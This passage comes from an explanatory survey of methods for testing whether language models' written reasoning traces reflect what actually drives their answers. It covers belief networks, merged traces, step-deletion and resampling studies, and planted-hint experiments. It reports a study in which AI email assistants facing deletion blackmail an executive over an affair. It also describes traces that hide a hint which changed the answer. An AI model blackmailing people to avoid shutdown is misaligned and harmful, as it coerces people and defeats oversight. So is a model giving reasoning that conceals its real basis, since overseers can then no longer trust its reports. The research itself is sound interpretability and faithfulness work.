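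The score may still help identify failures, though the sample is small and covers only one kind of puzzle. Ten traces that failed to solve the puzzle averaged 0.055, compared with 0.127 for 35 successful ones on grids of matching sizes.

Banfi and colleagues tested shape more directly by training a neural network to predict whether a trace's final answer was correct. Its input included the position of each step, the number of links into and out of it, and the type and strength of each link, but none of the text. On traces from three small reasoning models answering graduate-level science questions, its predictions were right 70.5%, 65.4% and 64.8% of the time. A baseline given only the trace's length was right 65.9%, 57.6% and 61.4% of the time.

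Correct and incorrect answers were not equally common, which can inflate accuracy. On macro-F1, which counts both classes equally, the predictor scored only 62.0, 58.2 and 51.5. Much of its advantage over length also came from the link types, which a language model had assigned after reading the text. When Banfi and colleagues hid these types for the first model, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, almost the same as for length alone, so the arrows themselves added very little.

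The predictor was still useful for choosing among answers. In a different test with five traces per question, it picked one with a correct answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for an average trace. When predicting failure, it put more weight on steps that combined many earlier steps. This seems to conflict with the flow-efficiency score, which rises when claims converge. Banfi and colleagues caution that such patterns are associations and don't show what caused the errors.

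They trained a second predictor to find the faulty steps themselves, again from shape alone. It correctly identified only 7.9% of the steps that a language model had judged wrong and 7.0% of those judged partly wrong.

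## Building a network from many answers

A trace contains only the reasons that a model wrote in one run. To learn more, an observer can ask the model about individual claims, collect several traces, or change the question and see how the answer changes. Researchers have built networks in all three ways. Asking about claims and changing the question do not require a trace, so these methods also suit closed models whose traces are hidden.

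### Asking for reasons backwards

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, described an early system of this kind, called REFLEX. It turns each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question into a statement and then asks a language model three things:

- Which other statements would together imply this one?
- Is each statement true, and how confident is the model?
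- Do the supporting statements really imply it, and how confident is the model?

The program then prompts the model for reasons behind the supporting statements, up to five levels deep, and adds the negation of each statement. The network for one question averages more than 350 nodes. Each rule links a set of premises to a conclusion, so it is a justification $(S, c)$ with a confidence attached. Kassner and colleagues used the model's own scores as confidences, but an observer who sees only outputs could estimate them by asking each question many times.

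The answers often conflict. In one example, the model accepted both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, and was more confident about the spiders. REFLEX resolves such conflicts with a constraint solver, a program that searches for the cheapest way to make everything fit. Reversing one of the model's answers costs the model's confidence $c_s$ in that answer, and breaking a rule costs the confidence $c_r$ in that rule. The solver minimizes

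$$\sum_{\text{reversed } s} c_s + \sum_{\text{broken } r} c_r$$

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime or composite, and the questioning produces these four claims. The confidences are invented.

| Claim | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: 91 is prime | True | 0.3 |
| Q2: 91 is composite | False | 0.2 |
| Q3: 91 = 7 × 13 | True | 0.8 |
| Q4: a product of two whole numbers above 1 is composite | True | 0.9 |

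The model is also 0.9 confident that Q3 and Q4 together imply Q2, which conflicts with its answer to Q2. The solver must accept at least one of the two candidate answers, Q1 and Q2, and accepting both costs 0.9. Its main options are:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep all four answers and break the rule | 0.9 |
| Reject Q3 | 0.8 |
| Accept Q2 and keep Q1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 |
| Accept Q2 and reject Q1 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

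The last option has the lowest penalty, so the system answers that 91 is composite and gives Q3 and Q4 as its reasons. But if the model's confidence in Q3 had been only 0.4, the solver would have rejected a true equation and kept the answer "prime". Making the claims consistent makes them more accurate only if the model tends to be more confident in true claims than in false ones.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, using a model with 11 billion parameters. They measured consistency as how often the system accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the rule's premises.

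| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is unsurprising, because the solver is designed to remove violations. Accuracy hardly changed, so the repairs must have introduced about as many errors as they fixed. Missing rules contributed to about 30% of the 50 wrong answers the team inspected. For example, the system concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, because it had no rule about surviving with the other one.

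Another example shows why the network may not contain the model's own reasons. The model accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two claims imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. Yet it rejected the conclusion that heating ice leaves a puddle. The two claims cannot have been its reasons for that answer, because they support the opposite one. After the repair, the combined system answers "puddle" because of those two claims. Kassner and colleagues call the explanation faithful to the combined system and make no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

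The most consistent set of claims can also be wrong. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) uses a related method that marks pairs of statements as consistent or inconsistent, then divides the statements into accepted and rejected ones. In its example about Dutch cities, every optimal division accepts that The Hague is the capital, partly because the parliament and prime minister are there. A nearly optimal division accepts the true claim, that Amsterdam is the capital. Unlike REFLEX's rules, links between pairs also cannot represent premises that support a conclusion only jointly.

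REFLEX builds a new network for each question, so it does not detect when a model contradicts its earlier answers. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method for a series of questions about the same case. A program translates each answer into logical commitments, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they cannot, the program repairs the ones that conflict.

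### Merging several traces

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds one network from twelve reasoning traces, three from each of four models, instead of questioning a model claim by claim. An extraction program finds the steps in each trace and the premises of each step. It then groups steps from different traces that have the same meaning, using numerical similarity measures and then a check by a language model. Human reviewers agreed with 83% of the merges they inspected, and with 98% of the decisions to keep two steps apart.

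Two sets of premises merge only if they match completely. If one trace concludes that the library is closed because it is a public holiday, and another because it is Monday, the merged network keeps two separate justifications. The programs that extract a network from a single trace could not record separate justifications for the same conclusion. However, a trace that gives both reasons still contributes only one set of premises, so the network can miss that either reason alone was enough.

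Each claim $c$ receives a weight $W(c)$ based on $\alpha(c)$, the share of traces that contain it. For a claim without premises, $W(c) = \alpha(c)$. For any other claim,

$$W(c) = \alpha(c) \times \max_{(S,c)} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} W(p)$$

To calculate a conclusion's weight, the program averages the weights of the premises in each justification to get that justification's strength. It then multiplies the highest strength by the share of traces that contain the conclusion. Suppose all twelve traces conclude that the library is closed. Nine of them state both Monday premises, and six state both holiday premises. The Monday justification has a strength of 0.75 and the holiday justification 0.5, so the conclusion has a weight of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The program shows the Monday premises to explain the conclusion.

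The averaging can hide a weak premise. Suppose the premise that today is Monday appears in all twelve traces, but the rule that the library closes on Mondays appears in only three. The Monday justification still has a strength of 0.625 and outranks the holiday justification, even though it fails without that rule.

The program chooses the answer with the highest weight. On seven sets of questions in law, medicine, science and other areas, it was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among the same traces. It used about four times as many tokens. Two methods in which the models debated scored 69.5% and 70.3%.

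The merged network helped more when the vote was tied, which happened for about 5% of questions. On those questions it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for picking one of the tied answers at random. In one tax case, the traces split six to six between two answers. The wrong answer relied on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that appeared in only two traces, and the program chose the other answer.

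The networks also saved readers time. Eighteen volunteers looked for the main step behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. They were about as accurate with the networks as with vote tallies or debate transcripts, but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question, compared with 5.1 for vote tallies and 4.4 for debate transcripts. Parulekar and colleagues describe the weights as corroboration rather than verification, since several models can make the same mistake.

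Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, use a merged network to write a new trace. Their system, CRAFT, collects five traces from one model, removes steps with unusual vocabulary, and has a language model draw a network for each trace. Each link gets a weight between 0 and 1, based 70% on the language model's confidence in the link and 30% on the overlap in wording between the two steps. CRAFT averages the weight over all five traces, counting zero for any trace without the link, and discards links that average below 0.3. A link must therefore appear in at least two traces to be kept, and if it appears in only two, its weights there must average at least 0.75. The model then works through the remaining steps in order to write the new trace.

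CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four sets of logic and mathematics problems. With GPT-5.4-nano on competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, it scored 55.5%, compared with 48.8% for a majority vote and 33.7% for a single ordinary trace.

Agreement between traces explains only part of this gain. When Ling and colleagues ran the system with one trace instead of five, accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 54.9% to 48.8%, still far above the accuracy of an ordinary trace. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, accuracy rose from 97.2% to 97.8%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from filtering and rewriting the reasoning. The new trace may be a better argument than any of the original five, but it does not describe how the model reached its answer in any of those runs.

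### Measuring how much traces disagree

Researchers can also compare the networks without merging them. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025) measures how many edits it takes to turn one reasoning network into another, and treats large differences as a sign of uncertainty. Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHEVAL*, developed a faster version that also compares the meaning of the conclusions. If $g$ is the edit distance between two networks, adjusted for their size, and $s$ is the similarity of their conclusions, the distance between them is

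$$d = 1 - \left(0.4\,s + 0.6\,e^{-5g^2}\right)$$

In the GraphEval example, a laptop has 2% battery and a charger is within reach. Two traces recommend plugging in the charger and have $g = 0.18$ and $s = 0.98$, so $d$ is about 0.10. Three other traces recommend dimming the screen, two of them because of an invented claim that charging at 2% damages the battery. A majority vote would choose dimming the screen. GraphEval chooses the trace most similar to the others overall, taking into account how many of its steps they share, and in this case it chooses one of the charger traces.

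GraphEval scores a set of traces by averaging $d$ over all pairs and calculating coherence as $1/(1 + \text{average } d)$. Revalor and colleagues generated 20 traces per question and compared coherence with a measure of faithfulness. For the latter, they showed the model more and more of a trace and checked whether it reached its answer before the reasoning was complete, which would suggest that it did not need the remaining steps.

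Lower coherence went with lower faithfulness in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question set, but the relationship was usually weak. The median correlation between incoherence and faithfulness was between −0.13 and −0.19 for each of the three models, although one combination reached −0.54. A correlation of −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in faithfulness, so the incoherence score is a poor guide to whether the reasoning on a particular question is faithful.

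Choosing the most central trace, as GraphEval does, also had mixed results. Compared with a majority vote, it lowered a small Llama model's accuracy on medical questions by 9 percentage points but raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on five of six question sets. When only one method was right, the reasoning behind the correct answer was sound 71.8% of the time if it came from GraphEval and 46.9% if it came from the vote.

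Coherence is also high when a model repeats the same mistake in every trace, as Revalor and colleagues acknowledge. It would be high too if a model recalled a greatest common divisor every time but wrote out Euclid's divisions anyway. The model's 20 networks would match almost perfectly, but none would show that it had recalled the answer.

### Changing the input

If a patient's description no longer mentions sensitivity to light, does the model still diagnose migraine? Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use many such changes to draw a network of concepts that affect a model's answers. Their method has four stages:

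1. The model classifies a set of texts, for example as migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish these classes, such as headache. For each text, it records which diagnoses each concept supports.
3. It rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time, then rewrites the results, and so on for 11 rounds.
4. A causal discovery program, which looks for cause and effect in statistical patterns, draws arrows among the concepts and from concepts to the diagnosis.

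For example, the model might change "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning." The program accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did.

There is no correct network to compare the result with, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts with arrows to the diagnosis could predict it. Across the three models tested, these concepts predicted the diagnosis 63–67% of the time, compared with an average of 56–61% for other combinations of concepts and 33% for guessing. The arrows therefore contain some information about what affects the diagnosis, but these concepts fail to predict about a third of the diagnoses.

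The method also depends heavily on the model's own account, because the same model proposes the concepts, labels them and rewrites the texts. It works only under the assumption that the text affects the answer solely through the listed concepts. If a patient's name affects the diagnosis but the model never proposes it as a concept, the network will have no arrow for that effect. Changing the text can reveal an influence that the model would not report, but only if someone thinks to make that change.

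### One answer or a general tendency

| Network | Evidence | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| REFLEX's belief network | Separate questions about many claims | A consistent set of claims close to the model's answers, after repair |
| Merged traces | Several runs on one question | Which steps and justifications recur across runs |
| Concept network | Answers to many altered texts | Which features of the input tend to go with which answers |

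Suppose a model tells a user that the library is closed, and in this run it relied on the public holiday. REFLEX could still give Monday as the reason, because the model accepts the Monday premises when asked about them. A merged network could do the same, because most other runs mention Monday. A concept network could correctly show that both facts affect the answer across many prompts without showing which one the model relied on in this run.

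All three use evidence from other runs, so they show the basis of this answer only if the model relies on the same reasons every time. Its stated reasons do vary. Parulekar and colleagues found that traces from a single model shared only 36.9% of their steps. Their program also picks the strongest justification separately at each step, so the explanation it displays can combine parts of different traces into an argument that appeared in no single run.

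One reply is that we should often look for a model's stable tendencies rather than the basis of a single answer. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model wants to know how the model will handle the next thousand patients, and it can learn more about that from a stable tendency than from one run. Some theories of belief also support this view. *AI Wellbeing* describes dispositionalism, on which believing something means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly treats consistent answers to direct questions as a sign of belief, but warns that question answering is a narrow test and the consistency may not extend to other settings.

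There is good evidence that capable models have such tendencies. Smolin and Wilder studied how a model's inferred degree of belief related to its decisions in two subject areas, then used that relationship to predict its decisions in a third. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60–80% of the variation.

Some beliefs are also more stable than others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures how often a belief remains above a threshold when combined with each of the other statements that the model does not reject. Among beliefs that a model held about equally strongly, the less stable ones usually shifted more when a user challenged them. The measure uses activations, so an observer with only outputs cannot calculate it.

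These studies concern what a model believes, though, and a model can keep the same belief across runs while its reasons change. Concept networks come closer to measuring a tendency to rely on particular reasons because they track how answers change when the input changes, which is the right kind of evidence on the dispositional account of basing.

A general tendency is less useful to someone affected by a single decision. If an applicant's name changes a hiring model's recommendation in one run out of 20, a network that keeps only recurring links will probably leave the name out. That network may satisfy the employer, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether their name changed the recommendation in their own run. Even a dispositionalist can take that question seriously, because a run develops its own tendencies as the model writes, as Smolin and Wilder found. To study those tendencies,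 an observer has to regenerate the rest of that trace from a point inside it.

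## Testing links by removing and regenerating steps

An influence network shows which steps of a trace affect later steps or the final answer. To draw one, an observer changes a step, lets the model write again, and compares the result with the original. Researchers have done this in several ways, and the method affects which links they find.

### Deleting one step

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, delete one step, keep all the others, and have the model write a later step again. Let $q$ be the question, $s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}$ the steps before step $t$, and $M$ the next step that the model writes. Step $c$ influences step $t$ if

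$$M(q, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \ldots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two results differ in meaning. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token and any difference must come from the deletion. A second language model rates how similar the two versions are on a ten-point scale. Ratings of 2 or lower count as a change, ratings of 8 or higher count as no change, and the cases in between are left out.

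Suppose a trace reads:

> (1) Today is Monday. (2) The library closes on Mondays. (3) So it's closed today. (4) The user should come back tomorrow.

If an observer deletes step 2, the model will probably still write step 4, because step 3 still contains the claim that the library is closed. The deletion test measures only direct influence, so it finds no link from step 2 to step 4. An observer can't recover the indirect influence by following the links from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, because the test can't measure either of them. Deleting the step immediately before the target returns the model to the point where it wrote that step, and at temperature zero it will write the deleted step again. The test therefore misses all links between neighboring steps, which include many of the justifications.

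### Resampling the rest of the trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, discard everything after a chosen point and let the model finish the trace 100 times. They do this from just after a sentence $S_i$ and from just before it. When the model starts from just before, it writes some other sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$. Often $T_i$ says much the same thing, so they keep only the continuations in which its meaning is different. They then compare the final answers:

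$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the answer when the model keeps $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when it writes something different. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. Suppose the model concludes that the library is closed in 90% of the runs that keep "The library closes on Mondays", but in only 50% of the runs with a different sentence. The importance of the sentence is then

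$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

Because every later step can change, this method measures total influence, including the influence of step 2 on step 4 through step 3.

Bogdan's team applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analyzed one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one trace, at 100 continuations per sentence, would take about 14,400 continuations.

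In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 takes only three, 110. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Sentence 13 is a plan, so a justification network would leave it out. In general, Bogdan and colleagues found that plans and expressions of doubt influenced the answer more than calculations and recalled facts did.

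An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point.

The same continuations also show links between sentences. The influence of $S_i$ on a later sentence is the probability that the later sentence appears, in the same or similar words, when the model keeps $S_i$, minus the probability when the model replaces $S_i$. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of a later double-check by 0.22. An influence network therefore needs negative links for steps that make other steps less likely. Negative links are different from attacks, since a total doesn't contradict the decision to check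 it.

The importance score has two weaknesses, which Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, point out. It doesn't show whether a step moved the model toward its answer or away from it, and it becomes very noisy when the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few of the continuations are different enough to use. They instead measure a step's advantage:

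$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{step kept}) - P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{step not yet written})$$

In one geometry trace, the sentence "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no measurable effect. A similar later sentence, about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

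However, a step that the argument needs can have an advantage of zero if the model was certain to write it. If the model would always have written "The library closes on Mondays" at that point, its chance of reaching the answer is the same just before the sentence as just after it.

### When deleted steps come back

Models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides its influence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove it repeatedly. They regenerate the trace from the target sentence and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they regenerate from that sentence, repeating this until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. They then calculate importance as before, but use only continuations in which the idea never appears.

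They tested this on a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. They took 20 traces from each of four open-weight models, all leading to blackmail. Sentences that expressed a wish to survive, such as "My primary goal is survival," had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail (importance 0.001 to 0.003). Plans, such as threatening to expose the affair, had a larger effect. Without the correction for returning ideas, all types of sentence had similar scores.

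Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalizations and do not drive the blackmail. Their results are reasonable evidence that writing those sentences has little effect on whether the model blackmails. They are weaker evidence that survival is not the motive, because the prompt still tells the model that it will be wiped, and the model may represent that threat internally without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues accept that the text and the internal representations may differ.

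Choosing continuations by what they leave out tends to exaggerate the effect of plans, so their high score is less informative than it looks. A trace that never includes a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever made the model change direction. The same bias would probably have raised the score for statements about survival, which makes their low score more convincing.

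Removing one idea at a time can also miss an influence that is spread over many steps. In another experiment, Macar's team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the hint, pasted the opening sentences of each trace under the same question with the hint removed, and let the model continue. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for much of it.

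### Blocking attention to a step

Deletion, resampling and resilience tests need only text, if the observer can edit a trace or continue it from the middle. Attention masking requires access to the model's internal computation, because it blocks attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence, in every layer, while the model processes the rest of the unchanged trace. They then measure how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence.

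| Method | What the observer changes | What stays fixed | What the observer compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes one step | All other steps before the target | The meaning of the target step | Edited traces |
| Resampling | Lets the model replace a step and everything after it | The steps before it | Final answers, or whether a later sentence appears | Traces continued from the middle |
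| Resilience | Resamples again whenever the idea returns | The steps before each return | How many rounds the idea survives, and the outcome without it | Traces continued from the middle |
| Attention masking | Blocks the model from reading one step | The whole text | Token probabilities in later steps | Activations |

Masking and resampling gave only slightly similar results for which sentences influence which. For each trace, Bogdan's team calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two methods rank the links identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27), rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, because the measurements are noisy and masking isolates direct influence while resampling includes indirect influence. The correlation supports the view that both methods detect something real, but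 an influence network drawn with one method may look very different from one drawn with the other.

They also looked for sentences that receive unusually strong attention from later text. Some of the model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention, focus on a few earlier sentences, and these are mostly the same sentences from head to head. Disabling 512 of these heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads reduced it to 37%. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have more influence on later sentences, but that correlation was also weak, at 0.22. This method, too, needs access to the model's internals.

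### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Levy and colleagues used their deletion test to check whether people can see these influences in the text. Each of their 50 questions showed a grade-school mathematics problem and a model's trace up to a target step, with four earlier steps marked. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the changed target began. The traces came from the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

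The 80 participants all spoke English as their first language and had at least a bachelor's degree, and they spent an average of 52 seconds on each question. They chose the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science or experience with AI made no significant difference.

Combining the participants' answers helped a little. For 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same step. That step was right for 10 of the 25 (40%), compared with about six expected from guessing.

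Levy's team show that people are very bad at predicting the effect of deleting part of a trace. They conclude that there is a fundamental gap between how people interpret a trace and how the model uses it. But many of the deletions didn't change any reasons, so the study doesn't show that people misread the model's reasons.

In one question, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The model calculates a total of $64 in the trace, and the target step is "Wait, is that right?" The correct choice is the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted it, the model followed the same calculation with "Therefore, the total cost should be..." instead of stopping to check. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but "Okay, let's see" is not a reason for anything. Three of the nine example questions printed with the study have a correct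 choice of this kind. The other two choices are "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and "First, let me break down the problem into parts."

Participants could also be marked wrong for choosing a real premise. In another trace, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target step is "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most participants chose the statement about Charleston, which the target depends on. But the trace repeats that statement immediately before the target, so deleting the first copy changed nothing, and the choice counted as wrong.

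Repeated premises may help explain why participants scored 21% on the traces from Qwen3, which is below chance. People who look for premises will do worse than guessing if most premises have a second copy. Participants scored 38% on the traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the result depends heavily on which model wrote the trace.

### Easy problems and edited traces

Both models solved every problem in the study. Levy's team chose easy problems so that participants could follow the reasoning, but on such problems a model can often recover from a missing step by going back to the question. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They found that smaller Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, wrote fewer responses with any consequential step on easier sets of problems, including the set Levy's team used. If deleting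 a step can rarely change the answer, most of the changes the test finds will be in wording or in the order of the work.

Another problem is that a trace with a missing sentence may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model may be reacting to the odd text rather than to the missing step. Macar and colleagues studied a related case, in which they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model blackmailed someone. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point in the trace had a much larger effect, and in some cases they stopped the blackmail completely.

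This suggests that artificial edits can understate a step's influence, but the evidence doesn't transfer easily to the reader study. Macar's team inserted sentences rather than deleting them, and their results for mathematics showed the opposite pattern. In the blackmail scenario, 25% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately around them, compared with 11% of model-generated sentences. On mathematics problems, the figures were 9% and 32%. It is therefore unclear whether editing makes influence look weaker or stronger in mathematical traces like those in the reader study.

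### Predicting influence on the answer

Du and colleagues avoid several of these weaknesses by measuring influence on the final answer, including harder problems, and always continuing from text that the model had written itself. However, their readers were language models rather than people. In their main test, they took traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off and continued each one 50 times from every step. Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential.

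Language models without special training were poor at finding consequential steps. Du's team then trained models for the task and checked the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked as most important. In traces with wrong answers, 55–60% of these steps were consequential, close to the maximum of about 61% that measurement noise would allow. In traces with correct answers, only 8–16% were, compared with a possible maximum of 72%.

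The text therefore carries useful information about where a trace goes wrong. Part of that success may be easy to achieve, since the turning point in a wrong trace is often the sentence that states the answer. For correct traces, even a trained reader mostly fails to find the turning points. This is better evidence of a gap between what the text shows and which steps influence the conclusion than the study with human participants, because these steps did change the conclusion. But it still concerns only turning points, so a reader gets no credit for correctly identifying a premise that the model was certain to write.

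Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked instead how much of a trace a model needs. They removed steps one at a time, and kept a removal only if the model still usually gave the correct answer when made to answer immediately. The remaining steps also had to be text the model was reasonably likely to write. They used only problems the model could not solve without a trace, and analyzed the shortest opening part of the trace that was enough for the answer.

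Removing steps in random order left an average of 28% of them, across five models and two sets of problems. Ranking the steps by each model's own internal signals left 25%. When a strong language model selected and ranked the steps that seemed to matter, 37% were left, so reading the text was worse than choosing at random for finding a small set of steps that was enough.

The language model may well have kept steps that a written proof needs but that the solver can carry out without writing them down. The experiment shows that the remaining steps are enough for the solver, but not that the solver did not use the removed steps when it first solved the problem.

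### Comparing masking scores with links in the text

Lee and colleagues found that masking scores predict the links in a text no better than picking the nearest earlier steps. This finding needs similar care in interpretation, though it held for both models they tested, on mathematics and science problems.

The nearest-steps rule is hard to beat. According to the annotation program's instructions, the source of a link is usually close to the step it leads to, so the rule will find many links using distance alone. A more revealing test would compare steps at the same distance. If steps ten sentences back have higher masking scores when the text cites them as premises, masking detects something about the stated reasons that distance can't explain.

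Masking scores also average the effect over all the tokens in a sentence, which can hide a strong effect on one number. In "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20", the premises determine the two numbers and perhaps the names, while most of the other words depend on grammar and style. A nearby sentence can get a high score just because it makes certain phrases more likely. The text links also contain errors because a program drew them, which limits how well any score could predict them.

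The team's manual check showed that annotation errors explain only part of the mismatch. The result shows that masking scores and stated networks predict each other poorly. It doesn't show that models ignore the premises they state, because the scores combine influence on what a step claims with influence on how the model words it.

### Separating wording from conclusions

To separate these two kinds of influence, an observer has to change what a step says and trace the effect through to the final answer. One problem in the reader study describes a dance class of 20 students in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The trace includes the step "That leaves 20 − 4 = 16 students remaining." A quarter of 16 is 4, which leaves 12 students in hip-hop, or 60% of the class.

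If the step said that 12 students remained, a quarter would be 3, and the 9 students left for hip-hop would be 45% of the class. The observer can compare three changes to the step, and let the model finish the trace many times after each one:

| Change to the step | Result if the step affects only the wording | Result if the model relies on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Say the same thing in other words | The next sentence may change, and the answer stays at 60% | The next sentence may change, and the answer stays at 60% |
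| Replace it with filler of the same length | The next sentence may change, and the answer stays at 60% | The model works out the number again or makes more mistakes |
| Change 16 to 12 | The answer stays at 60% | The answer tends to move to 45% |

The third change is the most informative because it predicts a particular wrong answer, 45%. General confusion might produce many different errors but is unlikely to produce 45% repeatedly.

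The same comparison would improve the study with human readers. One group could predict which deletion changes the next sentence, as in the original study, while another predicts which altered step changes the final answer. If the second group did much better, the 29% score would mainly show that people can't predict wording. If both groups did badly, there would be much stronger evidence that the stated reasons differ from the model's reasons.

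Some existing experiments use parts of this design. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses chains of two to six lookups among facts about invented names, so the model can't recall the answers from training. The researchers alter one step and count it as load-bearing only if the model gives the answer that the alteration implies. As a control, they make the same kind of change at a random place outside the steps. Both changes are to the model's activations, so the method as it stands doesn't work from outputs alone.

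*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests each step by adding small random amounts to its numbers, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. The second test matters for the dance class because the model can calculate 16 from earlier steps that give the class size and the four contemporary dancers. If those steps are intact and 16 is changed to 12, the model may ignore the change and still answer 60%.

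Cutting the trace short doesn't solve this problem. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the researchers corrupt a step and remove everything after it. They note that a weak effect can mean either that the model relied little on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

Changing the number has a similar limit. If the answer moves to 45%, the observer has good evidence that the model used the altered number in that run. If it stays at 60%, the model may have ignored the step, noticed and corrected the mistake, or had another sufficient route to the answer. The new continuation may show a correction, but the other two possibilities can produce the same text.

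## Influences the written reasoning leaves out

Removing or rewriting steps can test only what the model wrote. To detect an influence that the trace leaves out, an observer has to change the prompt instead. Researchers usually plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it.

### The planted-hint experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
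2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the runs in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the traces of those runs mention the cue.

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day and correctly answers Jupiter. The observer adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Saturn", and the model switches to Saturn. Its trace reads: "Saturn turns once in about ten and a half hours. Jupiter is larger, so it takes longer. So Saturn has the shortest day." The trace doesn't mention the professor's opinion, even though adding it changed the answer.

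The stated network has a justification that runs from the rotation times to Saturn. It could misrepresent the basis in several ways:

- A missing premise: the model treated the professor's opinion as evidence, but the network has no node for it.
- A false link: the trace presents the rotation times as the reason, but they played no part in producing the answer.
- A justification added afterwards: the model settled on Saturn first, then wrote that Jupiter takes longer because the answer required it.

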